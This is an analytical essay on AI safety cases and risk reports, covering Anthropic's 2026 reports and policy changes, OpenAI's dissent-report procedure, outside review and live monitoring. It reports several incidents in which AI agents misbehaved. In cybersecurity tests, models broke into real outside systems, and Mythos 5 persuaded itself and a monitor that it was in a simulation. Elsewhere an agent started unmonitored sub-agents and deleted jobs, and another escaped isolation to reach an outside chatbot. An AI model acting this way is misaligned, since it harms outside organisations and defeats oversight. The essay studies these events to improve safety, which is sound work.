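The first report under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 was 104 pages long and added sections on weapons and on AI that automates research. METR judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. After seeing Anthropic's planned changes, METR (2026) updated its review and said it expected the company to revise the public report. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from its new Mythos Preview model as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low.

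The newest report appeared on 14 August 2026 and runs to 186 pages. It covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, known only as Model 2. The argument about misalignment now consists of eight main claims with many smaller ones beneath them. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, it breaks the risk down as follows:

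expected harm = P(it occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total is the sum of the three results. Mowshowitz agrees that this is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. The formula still shows how much depends on the first of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the models have unknown misalignment in many situations, and safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm. If the models were good at evasion, a lack of visible misbehaviour would be less reassuring and the safeguards would prevent less harm. If the chance of misalignment were 5% and the safeguards prevented only 10% of the harm, the expected harm would be 45 times higher. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

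Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that the eight pathways are sufficient. A developer that lists eight dangers and prepares for each has not learned how well it would cope with a ninth. Its defences against the eight would be better evidence of this if it had built them before seeing the list.

Much of what the August report reveals is unflattering to Anthropic. The problem that METR's questions had exposed in 2025 had returned in a different form, as bugs let a model's chain of thought affect its score in training. The bugs affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic admitted that it had found more of these leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. It thought the leaks had made Mythos Preview's reasoning harder to monitor.

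In another incident, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started more agents, which were also unmonitored. People noticed only because the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. These episodes count against the prediction that such documents suppress bad news, since an author determined to make the company look safe would have left them out. They also show that monitoring had the kind of gaps that could undermine the argument.

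### A test the reports did not plan for

On 30 July 2026, shortly before the August report appeared, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company found them by reviewing old transcripts (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment gave them access.

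The earliest incident happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

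After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". Yet it also thought that the arguments in the August report probably still supported "very low". The rating changed because the company trusted the whole argument less, not because a particular claim had turned out to be false. That response is sensible, and it follows from Ord and colleagues' formula for cases where an argument may be unsound. But the claims would have been more useful if Anthropic had said in advance what would refute them, as reviewers wanted DeepMind to do.

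The claim that Anthropic would notice misbehavior was weakened the most. In its pilot report, Anthropic had argued that detecting just a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw or restrict the model. In the August report, it argues similarly that a model attempting serious harm would have to think or act suspiciously so often that monitors would catch it at least once. If monitors had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, they would have an 88% chance of catching at least one in 20. But repeated attempts don't make detection more likely if nobody is watching that kind of activity. Nobody was watching the cybersecurity tests for about three months, even though the evidence was in the transcripts all along.

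The incidents do not strictly refute these arguments. The pilot covered older and weaker models, and both reports concentrated on models working inside Anthropic, whereas these tests ran in another company's environment. According to Anthropic's September assessment of the four cases, the models also did not try to conceal what they were doing, which fits the claim that they are poor at covert action. However, acting openly did not get them caught. One model, Mythos 5, recognised that uploading a malicious software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that this reasoning also persuaded a monitor.

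noze also reports that the September assessment contradicted the explanation Anthropic had given in July. The company now judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A separate test makes it harder to put everything down to a faulty connection. On 4 August, the British government's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet when testers had given it access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The September assessment did not cover that case. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.

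### How far to trust the company's account

Anthropic chose which problems to disclose, and Bowman has a reason to think the pilot was worthwhile because he led it. The embarrassing admissions are easier to believe than the claims of benefit, because the company gains less by inventing them. Readers still cannot tell how many similar problems Anthropic found and left out. Mowshowitz considers the August report mildly good news, but only if Anthropic has not withheld the worst findings.

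The outside evidence is mixed. METR's work confirms that preparing and defending the pilot led Anthropic to investigate something it had got wrong, though the reviewer's question exposed the mistake, rather than Anthropic's own search. Nothing in the series shows that writing the reports made anyone test less. But Anthropic had been writing them for more than a year before a competitor's failure prompted it to check whether its cybersecurity tests were cut off from the internet.

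The pilot was also an easy test of whether arguing for safety biases a search, because Anthropic had little to lose from a worrying result. It had already released the model, and its policy did not require the report. The company has since begun to review models before using them widely inside the company, when a bad result could still change the plan, but it has done its most thorough investigations after deciding to go ahead. For Model 2, it started with a limited deployment in places with better controls. Mowshowitz notes that the early review is much shorter than the full report, consists mostly of discussions among senior people, and relies largely on tests of earlier versions of the model.

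## Ways to build dissent and outside review into a safety case

Anthropic learned that it had been wrong about its own training because METR asked for details. A developer can't count on someone happening to ask the right question, so safety engineers and AI companies have proposed ways to make doubt a routine part of the work. Most of these proposals are meant to counter selective search or early stopping. They do little about diverted effort, because looking for flaws also takes time.

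### Listing the reasons a claim might be false

In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose that people should base their trust in a claim on finding and removing reasons to doubt it, not on collecting many favourable results. QNX's engineers did much the same when they recorded every doubt they could think of about their operating system.

Suppose a developer claims that its classifier checks every conversation with its model. The evidence is a log showing that the classifier checked 10 million conversations last week without an error. Someone could doubt the claim in at least three ways:

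| Doubt | What it attacks | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Some conversations never reach the classifier | The claim itself | Compare the log with the number of conversations the model's servers handled |
| The log counts a check that timed out as a completed one | The evidence | Overload the classifier on purpose and see what the log records |
| Last week's traffic does not represent next month's, when a new partner starts running the model | The step from the evidence to the claim | Find out whether a partner can connect without the classifier |

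*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* calls the doubt in the top row a rebuttal, because it would show that the claim is false. The doubt in the bottom row is an undercutting challenge. It shows that last week's log is a poor reason to believe that no conversation will escape the classifier, but it doesn't show that any will.

If the servers handled 10.2 million conversations, 200,000 are missing from the log and the claim is false. The developer can reroute those conversations and count again, or narrow the claim to the conversations the classifier checks and find another argument for the rest. A count like this might have exposed the contractor chats that bypassed Anthropic's filters for eleven months, unless the people counting had also left out everything labelled "internal use".

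Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number found, such as two out of three. This figure is not a probability, and a developer should not treat it as a score, because the remaining doubt might be the one that matters. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, sets a stricter stopping point, requiring assessors to continue until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They may accept a leftover doubt only after someone has assessed the risk it poses. In its argument about scheming, Google DeepMind listed several doubts itself and said the case would hold in the near future, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that the company had neither estimated the risks these doubts posed nor explained why they were acceptable.

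It also matters when a team looks for doubts. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins has the team stop after each layer of the argument and challenge it before building the next. His example is an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the layer below it covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. At this point someone can still easily ask whether those three hazards are enough, and might add a fourth, such as electric shock. If nobody asks until the end, the team may have gathered a lot of evidence about the original three and be reluctant to add another.

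This method works mainly against selective search, because the authors have to look for problems with their own case. It also makes it harder to justify stopping early, because one good argument does not settle doubts that are still open. But the authors usually write the list themselves. They may fill it with doubts they already know how to answer, and they cannot list a danger that nobody has thought of.

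### Giving the other side its own document

A developer could instead have someone build a complete argument that the system is dangerous. AI researchers have called such a document a "risk case". The term comes from Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod, but there it was a new name for the safety case itself, which would still have been a single document produced by the people responsible for the aircraft. Haddon-Cave wanted the name to make its writers think about risks instead of assuming safety, and wanted the document to be short, written in-house and easy to understand.

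Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that reviewers consider a risk case alongside the safety case, a recommendation that the International AI Safety Report later cited. In response, Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were supposed to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. They don't give the ministry's reasons. In any case, the decision is weak evidence about the AI proposal, because a ministry could reject a new name for one document and still see the value of a second document written by an opponent.

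The experiment by Tweney and colleagues gives some reason to expect the second document to help. People who had to find two opposite rules did much better than people told to disprove their own guess. Someone writing an opposing case likewise has something to build, and can succeed at it.

The DeepMind reviewers tried this. They took up Leveson's advice to set out to show that the system was not safe, brainstormed possible arguments, and developed the three most promising into "counter-cases" with claims and evidence of their own:

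- DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked the dangerous abilities. The tests were narrow and overlapped with one another, and DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging.
- DeepMind relied too much on human oversight. AI systems can act faster than employees, produce more than anyone can read, and all make the same mistake at once.
- DeepMind argued only from the finished product. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about how an organisation develops and runs a system.

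The third counter-case shows that writing an opposing case can raise problems that a list of doubts might miss. A reviewer who checks DeepMind's argument claim by claim can find a weak claim, but nothing in the argument would prompt them to ask how the company manages its engineers. Someone who starts from "this could go wrong" has no reason to stay within the argument's structure.

An opposing case can be as selective as the safety case it challenges, though, and reading both does not necessarily give a fair picture. The side with more staff and better access to the model will probably write the more convincing document, and inside an AI company that is likely to be the side that wants to go ahead.

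### OpenAI's dissent report

OpenAI has proposed a version of the opposing document for its own training runs. In the guidelines it published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify the practices and expected them to change. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
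2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team replies.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
5. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check that what it says is true.
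6. If someone finds a new problem that may invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company has a plan ready to pause every affected run at once.

The dissent report counters selective search, and the required reply stops the training team from ignoring it. But the reply gives the training team the last word before the review. A dissenter who could respond to the reply, or present the report to the reviewers in person, would be harder to dismiss. It also matters whether the dissenter shares a manager with the people who wrote the case.

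The veto lets a single reviewer's warning stop the run. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If one veto is enough, they will stop the run about 88% of the time, but if two of them have to agree, only half the time. A single veto also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer would wrongly reject a sound case 10% of the time, a single veto blocks about 27% of sound cases, while a majority vote blocks about 3%. A company that wanted fewer false alarms might start choosing reviewers who rarely say no. The reviewers' judgements are also unlikely to be independent, since they work for the same company and may all want the model.

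OpenAI also wants to make the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and to count this in performance reviews. That would encourage the leader to prevent incidents, but also to avoid finding them. The DeepMind reviewers recommend nearly the opposite, a no-blame culture in which the whole organisation is the author of the case. OpenAI could weaken the incentive to avoid finding incidents by rewarding leaders for problems their teams discover and report.

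卜 reported that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. By November, some related procedures were in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explained how the company manages its models' risks from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news site's summary of the post, reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders test the most capable models before release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold the model back.

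A required review could still be much weaker than the September procedure, with no dissent report and reviewers deciding by consensus. The company could show whether its review is that weak by publishing one redacted dissent report and the reply to it.

### Whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one

Someone assigned to write a dissent report has to argue against the safety case but may privately think it is fine. Psychologists have studied this practice, called "devil's advocacy", for decades and generally find it better than having no dissent.

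Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups that used a devil's advocate with groups that talked until they agreed. The groups with an advocate made better recommendations and examined their assumptions better. A third set of groups, in which two sides argued for opposing plans, did better still at bringing assumptions to light. The groups that sought consensus were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together, which may be one reason companies prefer consensus. Schwenk's meta-analysis (1990) also found that using a devil's advocate worked better than relying on expert advice that nobody criticised.

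Sincere dissent seems to work better, however. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), the most relevant experiment, directly measured selective search, here meaning whether groups sought further information that supported the option they favoured. It put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone already preferred the same option, and in others one person sincerely preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also had to use devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more to prevent the bias than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made the groups less confident that they were right.

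In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking than a devil's advocate. Hearing a devil's advocate could even lead people to come up with more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had now considered the other side.

In these short exercises, the critic could only talk. The author of a dissent report could have days to work and access to the model, and could present a test result. A colleague who discovers that 200,000 conversations are missing from a log can persuade others whether or not the colleague is sincere. The experiments are a better guide to dissent that rests on judgement, for example about whether a model's good behaviour in tests will last.

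Managers can also learn more from the fact that someone sincerely objected than from the fact that an assigned critic did. Suppose one safety case in ten has a fatal flaw, and staff object unprompted to 40% of the flawed cases and 5% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the chance of a fatal flaw from 10% to 47%. An assigned critic will find something to write about nearly every case, perhaps 99% of the flawed ones and 95% of the sound ones. The existence of the critic's report therefore leaves the chance at about 10%, and managers have to read it and judge whether the objection is any good.

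But sincere dissent depends on people feeling free to speak. If fear suppressed nine in ten objections, managers could learn almost nothing from silence and could easily mistake it for agreement. An assigned critic has permission to object and runs much less risk in doing so.

This became a practical question at OpenAI within two weeks of the guidelines. On 9 October, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that they had worked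 within its norms and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and said he was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR.

The public accounts do not show who is right about the dismissals, but the effect on dissent depends more on whether the remaining staff know what they may say and to whom. If they think the rules are unclear, they may keep quiet even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. The three asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and doing so would help whoever is right.

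A developer could get some of the benefits of both kinds of critic by asking staff privately how dangerous they think the model is, before anyone sees the draft case, and then assigning the dissent report to one of those who are most worried. The assignment would protect that person, and their objections would be sincere.

### What an outside reviewer needs

Outside reviewers don't depend on the developer for promotion and haven't spent months getting used to its assumptions. Outside review is therefore a remedy when a developer searches selectively for evidence or its managers would rather not hear about a problem. How well it works depends on what the reviewers can see, how much time they have, who pays them and what they may publish.

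The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps even with little access. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth in real use.

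They also spent much of their time reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had. They had to write their own definition of severe harm and their own account of how the model could cause it. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release the model. They say that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing documents.

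The review took about four person-months. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. A similar review in that time would have needed more than four people working full-time, even if they could have divided the work perfectly, and would have left no time for a second round after the developer replied. Reviewers who start during development can avoid some of this time pressure, but they may become attached to a project they have followed for a year.

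Outside reviewers can influence one another too, so the DeepMind reviewers each read the case alone and wrote down their concerns before discussing it. They recommend that reviewers also make their own list of dangers before seeing the developer's, because the developer's list will shape what they notice.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes in unusual detail the terms on which outside testers work. Some received early versions of models, versions without safeguards, or access to the model's chain of thought. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but assessors may still hope to be hired again. That incentive would be weaker if someone other than the developer chose the reviewer. METR avoided the problem in its review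 of Anthropic's pilot report by having no financial relationship with the company.

Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. In the contract excerpts OpenAI released, anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model counts as confidential. An assessor who finds a good reason not to release a model would therefore need OpenAI's written permission to warn the public before the release. The company has a legitimate interest in keeping some details secret, such as instructions for getting around a safeguard. It could protect them by reserving the right to remove specific passages, but not to block the conclusion.

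The DeepMind reviewers suggest that a developer that redacts evidence should say that the evidence exists, explain what part it plays in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions. The public would then know which claims it was taking on trust. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a claim has any evidence behind it.

Reviewers also need some assurance that the developer will respond. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders to examine how it had estimated the worst an attacker could do by training the models further. The review lasted several weeks and led OpenAI to change its procedure. The company recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. Readers could check those reasons, which they can't do when a developer only thanks its reviewers.

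OpenAI has since promised more access. According to Korbak and colleagues, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed on 12 September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The three feared that the company might use their dismissals as a reason to limit that access. OpenAI has also backed two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

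Auditors inside the company could catch things that someone reading only the finished document would miss, such as a test that staff planned and then dropped. But they can only follow up what they think to ask about, and answering each question takes time that staff might otherwise spend testing the model.

### Reopening the case when the evidence changes

Even a thorough review can go out of date within weeks. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes software that connects the claims in a safety case to live measurements. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where engineers choose a "safety performance indicator" for a claim and set a threshold at which the claim no longer holds. The paper shows how this could work with a safety case about cyberattacks.

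The claim about the classifier would suit this approach. The indicator could be the share of conversations for which the classifier has a record, and the threshold might be 99.99%. In the week when 200,000 of 10.2 million conversations went missing, the share would be about 98%. The software would mark the claim as false and flag every conclusion that depended on it. Someone would then have to decide whether the model could stay in use. This check could reveal within a week a gap that might otherwise last eleven months.

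This is the most direct remedy for early stopping, because the developer keeps collecting evidence after completing the argument. It could also reduce diverted effort, since nobody has to rewrite the whole document by hand when a number changes. Without something like it, developers tend to assume that old results still apply. The DeepMind reviewers note that when a model stayed below an alert threshold, the company treated that result as evidence about later models too, until the next scheduled round of tests. They wanted the company to explain in the safety case how long the case would remain valid.

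Automatic updates keep a safety case's figures current, but not necessarily its reasoning. If hacking exercises are a poor guide to real attacks, updating the scores every week makes the argument look well maintained without fixing it. Automatic updates will also miss a danger that nobody expected, because there will be no indicator for it. Cârlan and colleagues accept that getting the original argument right still matters most.

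Too many indicators can also be a problem. If a safety case has 30 of them and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, about a quarter of weeks will have at least one false alarm. Staff may learn to dismiss the alarms, or raise the thresholds until the alarms stop.

Warnings also have to lead to action, which is why OpenAI plans to pause training when a new finding may invalidate the safety case. The company has shown that it is willing to pause. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation, 日本時事新聞 reports. But that pause began eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, and it followed an actual breach. Pausing is harder when a finding only weakens an argument and nothing has gone wrong yet.

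A strict rule about pausing could discourage people from looking for flaws. An engineer who suspects one knows that confirming it may halt hundreds of colleagues' work, and may decide the suspicion is too vague to pursue. The developer can counter this by assigning the search to people whose own projects would not stop, and by scheduling it in advance so that no one has to justify starting it.

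## What happens when a developer cannot show that its model is safe

A company can be as reluctant to look for danger as an engineer who knows that a discovery might halt a training run. Its reluctance depends partly on which document it must write and partly on what happens if that document fails to show that the model is safe.

### What a developer gains by testing

Suppose a test has a one-in-five chance of revealing a serious danger in a new model. If the developer must show that the model is safe before releasing it, running the test raises the chance of release from zero to 80%. If the developer may release the model unless a regulator shows that it is dangerous, running the test lowers the chance of release from 100% to 80%. If nobody can stop the release, the test does not affect whether it happens, so the developer will run the test only if it wants to know the result.

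A developer that has to show its model is safe has the best reason to test it, but also the best reason to read the results favourably, because an unclear result could block the release. When nothing depends on the result, the developer can easily admit that it looks bad or ignore it.

| | A bad document blocks the release | Nothing follows automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The developer has to fill gaps in the evidence, but gains a great deal by interpreting it favourably | The developer still has to conclude that the model is safe, and can do so without gathering more evidence |
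| Risk report | Someone decides whether the reported risk is acceptable, so the developer gains by not looking for bad news | The developer can afford to be candid, and can also afford to do nothing |

The inspectorate for Sizewell B could reject a flattering safety case, whereas Greenblatt's criticism applies mainly to safety cases that a company can ignore. A regulator that blocked releases based on risk reports would have to specify some of the tests, or developers could avoid a block by not running them. If a risk report cannot block a release, any pressure to act has to come from its readers.

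A block also constrains a developer less if the developer can remove it. An AI company can do that by rewriting its own policy, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant cannot abolish the inspectorate.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* combined something close to a safety case with a promise to pause. From October 2024, it required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below certain capability thresholds. If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to add stronger safeguards, or pause if it could not add them in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the policy also had an escape clause. In its later form, the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

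On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. The chief executive and a designated officer approve each report and decide whether to go ahead. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

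The company still says it will delay very capable models if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or if all its competitors can make such arguments and it cannot match their safeguards. It makes no such promise for a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, when the temptation to hurry would probably be greatest.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, thinks the old version was distorting Anthropic's assessment of its own models. The next thresholds implied protecting the models from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without a pause in development or a comparable slowdown. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have greatly damaged the company and, in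 his view, done the public little good. He felt strong pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track.

Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. He was also defending a change he had spent a year promoting, which gave him a reason to stress the old policy's faults. But people rarely admit that their own company's incentives favoured a reassuring answer, and his admission supports Leveson's and Greenblatt's worries about motivated safety arguments.

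On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it had been able to, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case about the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out this capability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. The new policy dropped this capability threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

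An outsider cannot tell whether pressure influenced the decision about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had lowered the immediate stakes by promising beforehand to write a sabotage report for the model whether or not it crossed the threshold. That promise was sensible because it left the company with little to gain from declaring the model too weak to need a report.

Karnofsky does not reject consequences altogether, and he credits the old policy with much of Anthropic's progress against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Teams with other priorities cooperated because the company had publicly set that goal. The goal turned out to be achievable, but protection from the most capable states was not achievable in the time available. Consequences give a developer a reason to do the work if it can meet the standard, and otherwise to argue that the standard does not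 apply yet.

A developer that cannot meet its standard can also change it. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger safeguards, Anthropic amended its policy so that the security requirements no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such people, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time the company had. Both explanations may be true, but an outside regulator would have been able to reject the amendment.

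### When neither safety nor danger can be shown

The old policy required the ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons unless Anthropic had established that a model was far enough below the threshold. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed these safeguards. The company applied them anyway and released the model.

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon in a real laboratory. The results of an extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that, by the time they finish, the company has more powerful models.

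Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects companies to remain in it for a long time. He now thinks he and others were mistaken to imagine that a model would cross a visible line, early enough for the company to prevent serious harm but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

Suppose the evidence about a model is compatible with a yearly chance of catastrophe anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 100. The developer could not show that the risk is below one in 10,000, and a critic could not show that it is above one in 1,000. Whether the model is released then depends on which of them has the burden of proof.

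In 2025, Anthropic accepted that burden because it could add the required safeguards and still sell the model, although they cost money and annoyed some customers. If the safeguards had been impossible, the company would have had to pause because of the same uncertainty. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone, without convincing evidence of danger, would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. The old policy therefore worked as a safety-case rule only while the company could fail to show safety without seriously harming its business.

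The grey zone also gives reason to doubt that risk reports alone will lead to action. A candid report about biological weapons would say that the risk might be low or high, which people could cite to support whatever they already wanted to do, whether that was to stop the release or to proceed.

### Why critics saw a broken promise

Many people had understood Anthropic's promise to pause as binding. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they relied on it when deciding whether to support the company, and that breaking it makes future promises harder to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted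 the company held accountable for breaking its promise.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider regulation. If so, the commitments had effects even though Anthropic never had to keep them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed some of the details but agreed that many employees had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be. Thomas still considers the new policy an improvement.

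Broken promises matter for a risk report because a reader who distrusts it has to wonder what the company left out, whereas a safety case gives the reader an argument to attack. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy originally required outside review only for significantly redacted reports on very capable models. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewer, which weakens this objection somewhat.

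Removing the pause may also remove a warning. Williams and Freund think a company that stopped its own work would send a credible signal of danger and might prompt others to act. A report of unacceptable risk would not have the same effect if the company carried on. Chris Painter of METR warned that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

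Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had left the promise in place and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little to the danger even if it added a lot. They would rather a company admit what it will do than leave in place a commitment it will not follow.

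A company that is honest about its intentions may not be honest about its models, though there is some evidence that Anthropic is honest about both. Its risk reports since February have included embarrassing findings, and it has raised two of its risk ratings. In November, just before a planned stock-market listing, it announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. These disclosures fit Karnofsky's prediction that candour is easier when less depends on it. But Anthropic had also disclosed embarrassing findings under the old policy, and it changed the document and its consequences at the same time, so nobody can tell how much either change contributed to its candour.

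Karnofsky's experience is stronger evidence against letting a company judge itself than against attaching consequences to safety cases. Anthropic wrote the argument, judged whether it succeeded, and would have suffered if it failed. One remedy is to remove the consequence, and another is to have someone else judge the argument. Anthropic recommends the second for the industry as a whole, with third parties deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

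### Greenblatt's forecast and the pauses of 2026

Greenblatt had argued before the change that people should not expect companies to stop when they could not show safety. If a company builds AI within four years that outperforms the best human experts, he thinks it has less than a 20% chance of successfully making a "high-assurance" safety case. By this he means a thorough argument that the company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, and he gives a limit of 0.25% over the company's lifetime as an example.

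One obstacle is that a high-assurance case would probably require protection from the most capable states' top-priority hacking operations. Citing a report by the research organisation RAND, Anthropic says this is "currently not possible". Another obstacle is that the model might be scheming. Even if research on the model turned out well, Greenblatt might still see a 3% chance of this. The developer would need further evidence or safeguards to cut that risk twelvefold, to 0.25%. He thinks that would be difficult, partly because a company in a hurry would have little time to check whether its safeguards worked.

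Greenblatt expects no company to stop on its own until it can overcome these obstacles, since that might take many years and end its chances of competing. He does not think the more careful companies should stop either, because they can use their position to reduce the danger from others. But he expects them to accept short delays.

The events of 2026 mostly fit this forecast. In *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company held its Mythos model back for four months. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent reached an outside chatbot. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

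On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

These decisions count against a cruder version of the forecast, in which a company releases its model whatever it finds. The best counterexample is the release that OpenAI shelved because of the model's own bad results. Greenblatt had written elsewhere that a company without a good safety case would very likely go ahead anyway, and OpenAI did not. But OpenAI had evidence that the model behaved badly. A company that has only failed to find good evidence of safety might find it harder to justify the loss of revenue.

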